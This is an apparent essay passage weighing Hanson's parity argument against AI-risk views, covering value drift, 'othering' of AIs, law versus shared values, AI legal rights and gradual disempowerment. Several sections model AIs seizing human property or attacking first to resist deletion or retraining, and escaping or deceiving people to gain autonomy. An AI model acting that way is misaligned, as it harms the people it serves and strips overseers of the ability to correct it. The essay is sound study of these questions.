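Suppose Hanson is right that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants were as alien to us as a paperclip maximizer. He offers this as a reason to be calmer about AI. Carlsmith concludes instead that if human drift would also empty the future of value, anyone who wants to prevent that has a reason to control human drift as well, and still has a reason to fear AI.

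Carlsmith thinks people would want to leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection, so he isn't arguing that they should freeze their present opinions. He also denies that influencing which people come to exist amounts to brainwashing them. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and you push it towards a button that will create someone with better values, you haven't altered the first person's mind, because that person never existed.

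Hanson usually answers that we are glad our ancestors didn't control us. Carlsmith thinks this proves very little, because beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had interfered. He proposes asking instead whether the ancient Greeks would, on reflection, be glad that they hadn't made us more Greek. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then stopping later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

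But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with the change from the Greeks' values to ours. He seems to believe both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection and that we should follow their example by leaving the future alone. Together, these views imply that we should accept a future we would hate even if we understood it completely. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates the Greeks' horror. Hanson could agree, since he told Mowshowitz that people might come to approve of most strange futures. But he would then have to give up the claim that human values drift into anything like a paperclip maximizer's, and with it much of the parity between AIs and human descendants.

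Carlsmith still feels some discomfort about controlling the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to notice it. A reason for more control does not justify unlimited control. Hanson's warnings about world government and lost growth are a better reply to Carlsmith than the parity argument, because they apply even if value drift would be a disaster.

### Setting humans against one another

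In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the fragility argument applies to humans as well as AIs. By "atheism" he means a refusal to trust anything outside oneself to produce a good future. Yudkowsky doesn't trust nature or intelligence to do this but puts some trust in human hearts, and Carlsmith wonders what justifies that trust.

The worry comes from extremal Goodhart. People who make that argument usually don't specify how different two sets of values have to be before they diverge at the extremes. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take. Similarly, nearly all moral systems favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor, because people designed them to fit such cases. Further on, the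 red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

Utilitarians show how small differences in values could lead to very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. The two groups often read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Classical utilitarians might also split into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' universe as a waste.

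Carlsmith finds that the standard explanations of why AIs will go wrong also describe people rather well. Soares expects the first AIs to be messy tangles with no clear goal, whose final aims depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts, but human minds are messy tangles too. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs but nothing similar corrects its values, which is also true of humans.

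Carlsmith calls the idea that all humans would agree if they reflected for long enough a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. Many human wants also favor particular people, so people could still conflict even if they had the same values. Two perfectly selfish brothers might have identical characters and still fight over an inheritance, because each wants it for himself.

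Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that a person can't trust even her future self, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values. Only her present self would be fit to run the universe. Carlsmith doesn't believe this and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips. But avoiding the absurd conclusion requires weakening one of the premises, or adding some fact about humans that softens them, and the same remedy might work for AIs. For instance, if people are safe because their wants are easy to satisfy, developers could try to build AIs that are easy to satisfy too.

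Carlsmith's argument weakens the fragility thesis more than Hanson's review does. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply to Hanson that humans will stay similar enough to one another, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has said how similar is enough. He suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining anyone at all as dictator of the universe. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one person can overpower the rest. A commenter on his essay argued that if adding powerful beings who don't share your values always left you worse off, population growth would be bad for you, yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. The commenter made an exception for AIs that were warlike or that banded together against humans.

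Carlsmith takes little comfort from this, because AI might destroy the balance of power. Even without a dictator, something good would need to be strong enough to protect itself.

### What the answer depends on

Differences in speed and continuity distinguish AIs from human descendants only for a limited time. The parity argument depends more on how far human values can change and how much of them AIs will inherit, taken together.

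| | AIs inherit much of what we value | AIs inherit little of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human values can change without limit** | Parity holds from the start, and either kind of descendant might end up anywhere | AIs start out alien, and human descendants may become equally alien later |
| **Human nature keeps values within limits** | Parity holds at first, but only human descendants are sure to stay within the limits | Parity fails, and AI is a special danger |

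Hanson's argument holds only in the top-left box. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is strongest in the bottom-right box, though either box on the right would justify their alarm about AI in the near future. For people with genes and brains like ours, the evidence favours the bottom row. The column is much less certain, because nobody knows how much language models care about the human values they can describe.

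The parity argument is therefore weakest for the next century or so, while most of our human descendants will still have human bodies. It is much stronger for the far future, when ems and engineered humans may lack whatever now keeps our descendants' values close to ours.

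## Whether favouring humans over AI descendants is prejudice

If future humans are likely to stay closer to us than AIs will, at least for a century or so, then fearing AIs more is partly a response to evidence. But Hanson thinks much of the extra fear comes from "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He wrote in Quillette in April 2023 that frightened people often band together this way, by telling one another that the thing they fear is dangerously different. Most people now say they disapprove of othering humans, or even animals, but Hanson thinks othering AIs is becoming respectable.

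Hanson was answering a petition for a six-month halt to AI research, signed by ten thousand people, and a *Time* essay in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. He attributed the reaction partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which is stronger because nobody knows what future AIs will be like.

He also thinks othering is bad policy. Groups refuse to trade or share ideas with outsiders when they expect to do better by uniting against them, but in the last few centuries people have usually gained more by bringing enemies into their economy. Hostility could also create the danger people fear, because enslaved AIs might resent their treatment and revolt. Hanson argues that freeing them would cost owners little because AIs, like ems, would be so easy to copy that they would earn little more than their running costs.

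Hanson also does not think the line between humans and AIs matters most for people's incomes. He divides the world into three groups: AIs; the people who own AIs or the land, energy and hardware AIs need; and everyone else. If AI suddenly took most jobs, owners would do well, but most other people could starve without charity or insurance, no matter how human the AIs were.

### What Hanson heard in fourteen conversations

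In May 2023 Hanson used the charge of othering to explain why people disagree about AI. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he quotes a report on a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 3.9 per cent chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Hanson had heard a rumour that discussion narrowed such gaps for nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide but not for AI. This led him to record fourteen conversations about AI risk, including those that Lantz paraphrased.

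Hanson concluded that the best single explanation was *partiality*, which means favouring one's own side of some difference. In his experience, people who feel strongly partial to humans also expect AIs to be more selfish, deceptive and like one another, and better at plotting together. They also tend to think that AIs' experiences matter less. He sees the same pattern in people who favour their own race or gender and think badly of the other side's abilities and motives.

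Hanson treats the correlation between these opinions as evidence that partiality drives them. But a single factual belief could also explain the correlation. Someone who thinks that training fails to pass on human values has reason to expect AIs to deceive their makers and to drift further from us than our grandchildren will. Hanson allows that seeing differences may make people partial, as well as the reverse, and we can't tell from fourteen conversations which is more common.

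One reader suggested that Hanson was imagining minds with unfamiliar values, while his opponents were imagining a process with no values at all, such as automated factories that keep building self-driving cars after the last human has died. Few people would call it prejudice to care less about such factories than about humans.

### Fertile and infertile factions

In Lantz's account, Hanson tells Mowshowitz that we must always have some partialities, since evolution wouldn't work if every variant promoted all the others equally. He asks which ones we should keep after thinking about them, and starts with how each affects a person's lineage.

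In *Fertile Factions*, posted on 3 May 2023, Hanson calls a group *fertile* if its members tend to carry more of your genes or memes than the rest of the population does. Memes are ideas, habits and skills that people copy from one another. Helping a fertile group spreads some of your own genes or memes, so natural selection can favour the habit of helping it. Hanson's examples include family, home region, religion, profession and fandoms. A Welsh speaker who campaigns for Welsh-language schools, for instance, helps to spread one of her own memes, the Welsh language.

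Your own generation is an infertile faction, because younger people carry your genes and memes too. Your gender is another, since every child needs a parent of each gender. Hanson adds introverts, on the theory that if their number increases, each does a little worse until the old balance with extroverts returns.

One commenter objected that people who enrich their own children at the expense of the world a century later may still leave more descendants than their neighbours. That may be true, but they succeed by favouring their family, and Hanson already counts that as fertile. The same commenter argued more convincingly that a society with more introverts might become easier for introverts to live in, so the balance could shift.

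Selection wouldn't directly favour helping an infertile faction, so Hanson has to explain why people do it. He thinks selection gave us many separate habits of helping particular fertile groups, and that we generalised them into a simpler habit of siding with whoever seems most like us. He compares this to sex, where selection favoured the kinds that produce children but people came to want many kinds that don't.

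Among infertile factions, Hanson is most concerned about those that resist expansion into new territory. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, from 25 May, he imagines people on Earth who want to forbid anyone to leave, because settlers would change, grow rich and come to dominate. The ban would protect Earth's position, but the settlers would have carried the same genes, languages and religions as the people who stayed behind.

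Suppose that a faith has 40 million followers in a world of 100 million people, and that 900 million more people then grow up in space. If 40 per cent of the settlers keep the faith, its share of the population stays the same and its following grows to 400 million. If only 30 per cent keep it, its share falls to 31 per cent, but it still has 310 million followers. Its leaders have an evolutionary reason to oppose settlement only if they expect their people to do worse than average in space and care more about their share than their numbers.

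Hanson makes the same argument about mirror life, which would use mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Mirror children would need special food but would be immune to ordinary diseases. A ban on them would make evolutionary sense only for people who expected to be worse than average at having such children.

Hanson thinks opposition to AI fits this pattern. He says humans occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, and AIs would spread into the rest as settlers would through the solar system. If people did not permanently enslave them, AIs could take up our religions, professions and hobbies and carry them further than we could. He asks whether readers want to treat such minds as rivals when they could be allies in everything else readers care about.

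### Whether AIs are like settlers

If the 900 million settlers in the illustration were AIs, and 1 per cent of them kept the faith, it would have 49 million followers, slightly more than before but less than 5 per cent of all minds. If the humans later died out, it would have 9 million. If every other human tradition did equally badly, none would have shrunk relative to the others, but nearly all minds would hold values that no human tradition ever contained. In his argument about settlers, Hanson compares human groups with one another, so he leaves out a loss that they all share.

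The commenter on *Fertile Factions* raised this problem, saying that if artificial minds were completely alien to us, supporting them would end our memes. In Lantz's account, Grace makes a similar objection. Hanson tells her that fans of *Star Trek* and fans of *Star Wars* would both gain from expansion, because some AIs would join each side. She replies that minds so far from ours might care about neither. Hanson says that ChatGPT already cares because people made it care, and Grace says it can briefly pretend to. Hanson expects its descendants to care sincerely but admits that any descendants might forget what matters to us.

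AIs also differ from settlers in having no human genes. For people who count only genes, humanity is a fertile faction, because all the carriers of their genes are human. Hanson has to count memes as well. He began his 19 May 2023 *Overcoming Bias* post, "Which Of Your Origins Are You?", by observing that most people take in the values of their local culture and mix them with a genetic personality. A person therefore has at least two kinds of ancestry, and each can have different heirs. A baker's adopted daughter who takes over his shop continues his trade but not his genes. Someone who identifies with her culture could regard AIs as heirs if they inherited enough of it, while someone who identifies with her genes could not. Evolutionary theory doesn't determine which ancestry either of them should care about.

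### Explaining a loyalty and justifying it

Hanson's theory of why people favour humans is plausible, but there are rival explanations. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, the anthropologist John Tooby thinks human brains evolved to notice coalitions, and pay attention to race only as long as it predicts who is allied with whom. Edge's *Coalitional Instincts* argues that such instincts were an advantage because two people can beat one and three can beat two. If this is right, people may be wary of AIs mainly because they don't know whose side the AIs will take, which is a reasonable concern about a powerful newcomer.

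Researchers also disagree about whether evolution explains ethnic feeling, and ethnicity is one of Hanson's examples of a fertile faction. Pierre van den Berghe proposed that people evolved to favour their own ethnic group. Brigandt (2001) argued in *The Homeopathy of Kin Selection* that this theory can't explain ethnic boundaries and attitudes. Jones (2017) asked whether ethnic feeling could come from kin selection, in which natural selection favours helping relatives, and answered "No, Yes, and Maybe".

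Even a correct explanation would leave the moral question open. In Lantz's account, Aaronson tells Hanson that only moral reasoning, not evolution, can settle which partialities he ought to have. Hanson replies that an evolutionary reason could be a moral one. He had hinted to Mowshowitz that, because people often find it hard to know what they want, a theory predicting that they will want something may give them some reason to endorse it. He also expects creatures loyal to their lineage to outcompete those loyal to their present form, but this matters only to someone who already wants their lineage to last.

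Hanson's own examples suggest that fertility is a poor guide to what is right. He counts race as a fertile faction, yet almost nobody would accept that as an excuse for racism. He also tells Aaronson that society has strong norms against favouring one's own race, even though selection could favour doing so. Similarly, couples don't give up contraception when they learn why people evolved to enjoy sex. If fertility can't justify racism or make contraception wrong, it can't show that loyalty to humanity is a prejudice.

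Hanson's more modest argument works better. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he points out that many philosophers distrust a moral intuition if it arose by historical accident or if it favours the group of the person who holds it. If he is right about where people's feelings about AI come from, both objections apply to those feelings, so their strength is poor evidence that they are correct. He admits that being on the autistic spectrum probably makes him more tolerant of strange styles of thought than most people are, though he doesn't think this makes him wrong. His argument is a good reason to set these feelings aside and ask what else can be said for favouring humans.

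### When difference is a reason for fear

Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, argues that Hanson's charge of prejudice rests on two assumptions. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit murder, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to make the future worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both counts, and concludes that the extra fear must be arbitrary favouritism. If they are right on either count, his conclusion doesn't follow.

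Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder. If Bob is becoming powerful, you can reasonably hold your babies close and try to control him. You fear what Bob will do, so this isn't bigotry. Carlsmith accepts that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for people like Bob, and thinks we should be very wary of doing it again.

Nor does he think that Yudkowsky and his allies dislike minds for being made of silicon. Even tolerant people need to be able to say why it is acceptable to own a laptop but not a slave, and why a toy programmed to say a candidate's name shouldn't get a vote. When they condemn racism, they usually appeal to something that all the people involved share, such as humanity or the capacity to feel. So asking whether AIs share it isn't necessarily prejudice.

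Hanson claims that AIs will resemble us and behave about as well as we do, which Carlsmith calls "under-argued". Companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy, but Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude from this that AIs will have values like ours. A spy can do an ordinary job for years without sharing the employer's values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws and social pressure will keep protecting people if AIs come to hold most of the hard power.

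A commenter replied that Carlsmith had left out Hanson's point that people wrongly imagine AIs as a single bloc. Clever people could unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't try, because they want different things and don't think of themselves as a side. AIs may also divide along other lines and ally with different groups of humans. This part of the charge is fair, since prejudiced people typically treat outsiders as all alike. But AIs could be dangerous without uniting against us. One reader of *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* feared that humans would die as collateral damage when another kind of mind expanded, and several separate AIs could cause that as easily as one.

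### Being human as a proxy

Mowshowitz accepts that he is partial and defends his partiality. In Lantz's account, he says he demands more conformity from AIs than from his grandchildren, and that he would be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to. Hanson suggests Mowshowitz is using humanity as a proxy for other things he cares about, and Mowshowitz agrees.

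People use a proxy when they can't observe what they want to know. Car-hire firms charge young drivers more because they can't watch each customer drive. This is hard on a careful twenty-year-old, but the firm has nothing against the young. Antony (2022) notes in *The Importance of Being Partial* that people usually use "bias" to mean unfair prejudgement, but she argues that bias also has a constructive role in human life.

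Being human is a reasonable proxy, for now, for being able to suffer, enjoy oneself and grow attached to others, because nearly all humans can do these things and nobody can reliably tell whether an AI can. This justifies caution only until there is a reliable test. If an AI passed one, anyone who still dismissed it for not being human would be prejudiced in the ordinary sense. The proxy also works badly for ems, which would not be biological humans but would start out with human minds.

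### Barnett's impartial standpoint

Barnett, who thinks language models have made alignment look easier, goes further than Hanson. He considers preferring human values to AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial moral standpoint. He expects even unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts, so he sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than people do. He would be happy to give them legal rights and some control over the future, as he would human children who didn't share his exact values.

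The economist Tyler Cowen has a thought experiment that could serve as a reply, in which aliens come to Earth and want to enslave humankind for their own benefit. According to *Tyler Cowen on effective altruism (December 2022)*, he thinks most people would side with their fellow humans without calculating whether slavery would produce more happiness overall, and that some partiality is an inescapable part of human psychology. The summary includes the objection that we can't infer how people ought to be from how they are, which Aaronson could also raise against Hanson. Cowen's example also mixes partiality with justice, since an impartial observer could oppose the aliens simply because slavery is wrong.

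A better reply is that impartial people can still prefer some values to others. A judge may give a sadist's pain as much weight as anyone else's and still not want sadists to run the country. If AIs turn out as Barnett expects, he has a good case for giving them rights and a share in the future. If they fill the galaxies with activity but nobody is conscious to enjoy it, even someone with no special loyalty to humans should prefer a human future. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends on a forecast about what AIs will be like, much as Hanson's does.

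We could also owe respect to AIs that exist without having to create them. A couple who decide not to have a fourth child haven't violated anyone's rights. Aaronson makes a related distinction between wanting your group to dominate and wanting it to go on existing, and thinks far more people, including moral philosophers, would accept the second wish. Wanting humanity to go on existing supports efforts to prevent human extinction, but it doesn't show that humans should rule for ever.

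Barnett himself isn't wholly impartial. He gives considerable weight to people alive now, so he wants AI to arrive soon partly because he hopes it will help cure ageing. Some critics call this preference arbitrary. He replies that morality is itself arbitrary and that he chooses to value these people, but anyone who chooses to value humanity's future can say the same.

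## Shared law as a substitute for shared values

Even someone with good reasons to favour humanity has to decide what to ask of AIs. Yudkowsky wants them to inherit human values in detail. Hanson thinks it matters more that they share laws with us that protect life and property and settle disputes without violence.

### Choosing a country

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots, including AIs, they would like in the future. Most wanted them stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, the students said he should lose all his human privileges. Around the same time, he attended a workshop where two dozen experts were mostly happy for robots to be powerful but agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both the students and the experts had missed something.

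Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. They would want to live near people they knew, in a place where they could earn well from their skills, buy good things cheaply and be protected from robbery and murder. They wouldn't look for a country where everyone was weak and sickly, or choose one by its citizens' answers to the World Values Survey. Hanson thought we should choose robots in the same way, caring far more about peace and productivity than about the robots' tastes. Tastes would still matter a little. A hiker is better off if few of her neighbours like her favourite trail, while someone who loves Thai food is better off if many neighbours love it too, because more Thai restaurants will open.

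As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people can sell them useful work. During that period, Hanson wants robots to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law. He thinks people needn't care much what robots want if robots have to trade to get it.

Hanson expected our work to be worth little to robots once they far surpass us, and he compared our position then to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree needs affordable prices and a government that won't seize her savings, but not a job. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their property in a very rich and strange world, though they would no longer be central to it.

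The comparison takes for granted some values that humans already share. An emigrant can ignore surveys of values partly because people everywhere love their children and feel some pity for strangers. One of Hanson's readers also asked why engineers who can build robots that value obeying the law shouldn't give them our other values too. But Hanson thinks robots would have selfish reasons to obey the law, so his argument doesn't require them to value it for its own sake.

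### Why the strong might spare the weak

Many of Hanson's readers wanted to know what would stop powerful robots from exterminating everyone. He answered the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), quoting his essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). The essay compares a revolt by ems, which he then called uploads, to short people killing all the tall people overnight. Short people could plausibly win if they acted together. But they have tall friends, blond people might be next, and nobody could tell where the killing would end.

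In the 1994 essay, Hanson says violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore advises against banishing ems to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. In a footnote, he extends the argument to any AI that could want to revolt.

The 2009 post applies the same reasoning to retirees. Workers could kill them all and stop supporting them, but Hanson gives several reasons why they don't. Organising the massacre would be expensive, so the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. Retirees would hear about the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Many people love them or would think the plan immoral. And if it succeeded, the next such plan would be easier to organise, so each killer would have more reason to fear becoming a victim. Hanson saw no more reason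 for robots to exterminate humans than for us to exterminate everyone over a hundred, provided that robots gain power gradually and peacefully, live among us, and at each step respect the law that keeps the peace.

One commenter asked whether Hanson really thought genocide was rare, given the last two centuries. Hanson could reply that his account predicts violence where groups live apart. His reassurance would then depend on how well AIs and humans mix. Retirees are an unusually favourable example because they are workers' own parents and most workers expect to retire one day, whereas AIs will not become human.

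### When theft would pay

Grace at first thought laws would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as we are. She later changed her mind somewhat. Her post explaining why begins with the idea that theft seems worthwhile when the property's value to the thief, minus the cost of taking it, is greater than the value of whatever its owner would otherwise produce with it.

Suppose that all human property is worth 100 to the AIs and would cost them 10 to seize. While humans use it to produce things worth 95 to the AIs, stealing it would leave the AIs worse off, because they would gain 90 and lose 95. As machines improve, the things humans make may become worth only 30 to the AIs, who would then profit by 60 from theft. By this reasoning, people would be in danger soon after machines overtook them.

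Grace points out that this reasoning imagines one powerful AI dealing with one person. If there are many AIs, the law protects their property too. Suppose they own 10,000 between them, and that robbing humans would weaken the law enough that they would lose some share of their wealth, because they would have to guard against one another and would invest less.

| Share of the AIs' own wealth lost through weaker law | Loss to the AIs | Overall result of robbing humans |
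|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Gain of 60 |
| 0.1% | 10 | Gain of 50 |
| 0.6% | 60 | No gain or loss |
| 1% | 100 | Loss of 40 |
| 5% | 500 | Loss of 440 |

Even slight damage to the legal order can therefore make theft unprofitable. If the AIs owned a million instead of 10,000, a loss of 0.006 per cent would cancel the profit. By this argument, people might be safer owning a tiny part of the world than half of it.

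Assadi gives a present-day example in *The case for AI property rights*. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, which would give each of their inhabitants about $3,000. Assadi thinks people don't do such things because everyone would fear being next and there would be little to buy once others stopped working and investing.

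But most Americans would also think it wicked to rob Alaskans. Grace herself noted that nobody plunders the elderly or left-handers, but that this is poor evidence for the power of law because compassion could explain it just as well. She suggested looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought the law still usually protected them to some extent, but admitted that she hadn't looked into it much.

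*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Salib and Goldstein, describes one such case, quoting the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition. The Inquisition seized the assets of its victims, many of them rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners then became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants in general, because nobody could recover a loan from a debtor in the Inquisition's prisons. The damage spread far beyond the victims, as Hanson and Assadi would predict, but the Inquisition continued. It kept the money, while the rest of the country bore most of the losses. The table assumes that the AIs share the gains and losses, but a small group of AIs that kept all the gains might behave like the Inquisition.

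Grace accepts that an AI stronger than everyone else combined, as in a foom, could ignore the law. She is less worried about a world with many powerful AIs, because any AI that wanted to rob humans would have to win over a majority without the others finding out and punishing it. She mainly fears an obvious dividing line between AIs and humans. If every AI expected the rest to side against humans, the AIs would hardly need to conspire. They might also see humans as a special case, so that robbing humans would give no AI much reason to fear being next. The losses in the table would then shrink towards zero, and theft would be worthwhile again. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer with a wide variety of robots, including mixtures of human and machine, and with one law for all of them.

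### What shared values would add

Even perfectly secure law would give people only what they could make or buy. In another post, Grace asks readers to compare what they gain from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if its main goal were to please them. A lodger with a good lease can stay in a house as long as she pays the rent, but the owners would let their daughter stay even when she was broke, and would worry about whether she was happy.

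Grace nevertheless expects law to get more attention than values, and thinks it should, because people can check more easily whether someone has followed a rule. If a mind is much cleverer than yours, you can't predict how it will pursue its goals, so when it does something odd you can't tell whether its goals are good. Companies present a similar problem. It is hard for an inspector to find out whether a firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to establish that its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. An AI's programmers may know what values they tried to give it, but everybody else has to trust them. Grace thinks an AI's values might matter most, however, if it is the first and so powerful that only its programmers have any say.

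This is a good reason to rely on law among strangers, but it doesn't mean developers should neglect values. If the AIs in the illustration also cared a little about people, they would need a bigger profit before considering robbery.

### Legal rights for AIs

Hanson advised against treating ems as property, and similar proposals today would give AIs legal rights to protect humans. The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that current law would push humans and advanced AIs towards war. Because a company may legally delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, the AI has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to strike first. They model the situation with invented payoffs.

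| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A treaty wouldn't help, because if one side wiped out the other, nobody would be left to sue over the breach. Salib and Goldstein don't think giving AIs a right not to be shut down would be enough either. This right would burden humans and bring them no direct profit, so AIs would doubt that humans would honour it for long.

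"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 units to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

This total counts a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would, in general, just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. With one trade a day, that limit is about 20 per cent a year, and in peaceful times an AI's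 discount would be well below it. But an AI that saw a one in three chance of humans shutting it down within the year would still do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein also accept that war remains a stable outcome even with trade, since a side that expects an attack should attack too. They think legal rights would help partly by showing AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein's plan requires people to have something to sell. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because it gains more by using its chips for other work. But if it were short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein say their argument fails if human labour loses all value to AIs. They also oppose giving AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities,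 because they think these rights would make people less safe.

Their argument therefore applies while AIs and humans are still useful to each other. It doesn't cover Hanson's retirees, but Assadi's argument could. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), he says AIs that own property would come to rely on the property system and wouldn't undermine it by robbing humans. *Consider granting AIs freedom* offers another reason to give AIs legal rights. AIs with their own goals will probably want autonomy, and if they can get it lawfully, they have less reason to escape or deceive people.

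The evidence for these proposals comes from humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the people involved already shared most human values, so the studies don't show how well trade would work without shared values.

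### Germany in the 1930s

If law depends on shared values, it can't fully replace them. A Jewish family that left Russia in 1900 and chose Berlin by Hanson's tests would have found a growing economy, good courts and secure property. German Jews had gentile friends, partners and spouses, and many fought for Germany in the First World War. Yet in 1935 the Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship, and by the end of 1938 the government had ordered them out of business life. It did much of this through statutes and decrees, which ordinary officials and judges enforced.

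Integration didn't save the Jews of Germany. Too few other Germans feared that they would be next and opposed the persecution for that reason. The Nuremberg Laws drew the kind of clear line that Grace worries about, between Jews and other Germans. Hanson could reply that fear of being next would have been wise, since the regime went on to ruin the country, and that AIs may see further ahead than German voters did. But such AIs might also be better at judging when they could persecute one group and safely stop there.

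Grace uses "law" to mean rules that stop groups from dominating one another. She says that a statute allowing people to steal from the Lebanese would break the law in this sense, and she wouldn't count the Nuremberg Laws as law either. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the law harder to preserve, because AIs would have to keep refusing to single out a group even when they could change the statutes to allow it. They might refuse out of self-interest, as Grace hopes, but among humans this refusal has depended heavily on shared values.

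### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society without anyone robbing them. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and their officials can refuse to carry out an order. If AIs did all this work, governments would have much less reason to look after their citizens. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to what their citizens want.

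Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, stresses that this could happen even if AIs never revolted, disobeyed instructions or plotted together. People would hand over decisions because those who did would outcompete those who didn't. He thinks Cowen misunderstood the paper by assuming humans would own and control all the AIs, when many owners would choose to make theirs autonomous.

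Secure property might not be enough in such a world. Suppose a pensioner has an income of 100 and spends 20 of it on food and power. If AIs bid up the price of land and energy until food and power cost ten times as much, she will need 200 for them, even though nobody has taken any of her money.

To address part of this problem, Hanson had advised people in 1994 to spread their wealth across investment funds, property and other assets before wages fell. He said the same strategy would prepare them for AI. If the pensioner owned shares in land and power stations, she would grow richer as their prices rose. But many people own almost nothing. Hanson proposed that if politicians had to act, they should tax ems and compensate those who lost out, though he doubted that governments would manage it well.

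Kulveit and colleagues object that such plans give the state power over its citizens, because it supports them and no longer needs their taxes. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes appealing from one institution to another as a shell game. The state can rescue people from the economy, and voters or culture can keep the state in check, but the economy, the state and culture are all coming to depend less on people at the same time.

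The same could happen to the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AIs to be subject to law, to use contracts and courts, and eventually to make, interpret and enforce law. Hanson asks only that robots use the same law with us as among themselves, but a law that suited robots might do little for people. For example, a rule that gave every owner a tenth of a second to contest a seizure of property would treat everyone alike, but no human could use it.

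David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, discussed property with Robert Wiblin in August 2025. He imagined a small remnant of "legacy humans" who owned a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but produced nothing and made none of its decisions. He compared them to absolute monarchs who became figureheads. He thought it was unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their property rights, but he acknowledged that keeping them alive might be very cheap and that the outcome was far from certain.

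The comparison with oil states also gives Hanson some support. Several Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens and give them little say in government, which is close to the retirement he described. Kulveit and colleagues have therefore not shown that AIs would dispossess people they no longer needed, although Gulf rulers, unlike AIs, are human and belong to the same nation as the people they support. But they show that Hanson's case for the later period depends almost entirely on AIs' fear of one another, because by then people would have little to offer and little power to resist.

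### What a secure law would be worth

If the law held, people could keep their lives, homes and savings, and use them to support their families and projects. Even a very small share of the future economy might be a fortune. If the economy grew a millionfold and humans owned a thousandth of it, they would be a thousand times richer than they are now.

Yudkowsky would still count most of that future as lost, because he would also care what happened in the other 99.9 per cent. A law against robbing humans wouldn't make AIs conscious, or give them sympathy or a dislike of endless repetition. If value is as fragile as he thinks, they would fill their share with things that nobody could enjoy. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that losing the power to direct the world's resources would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fell.

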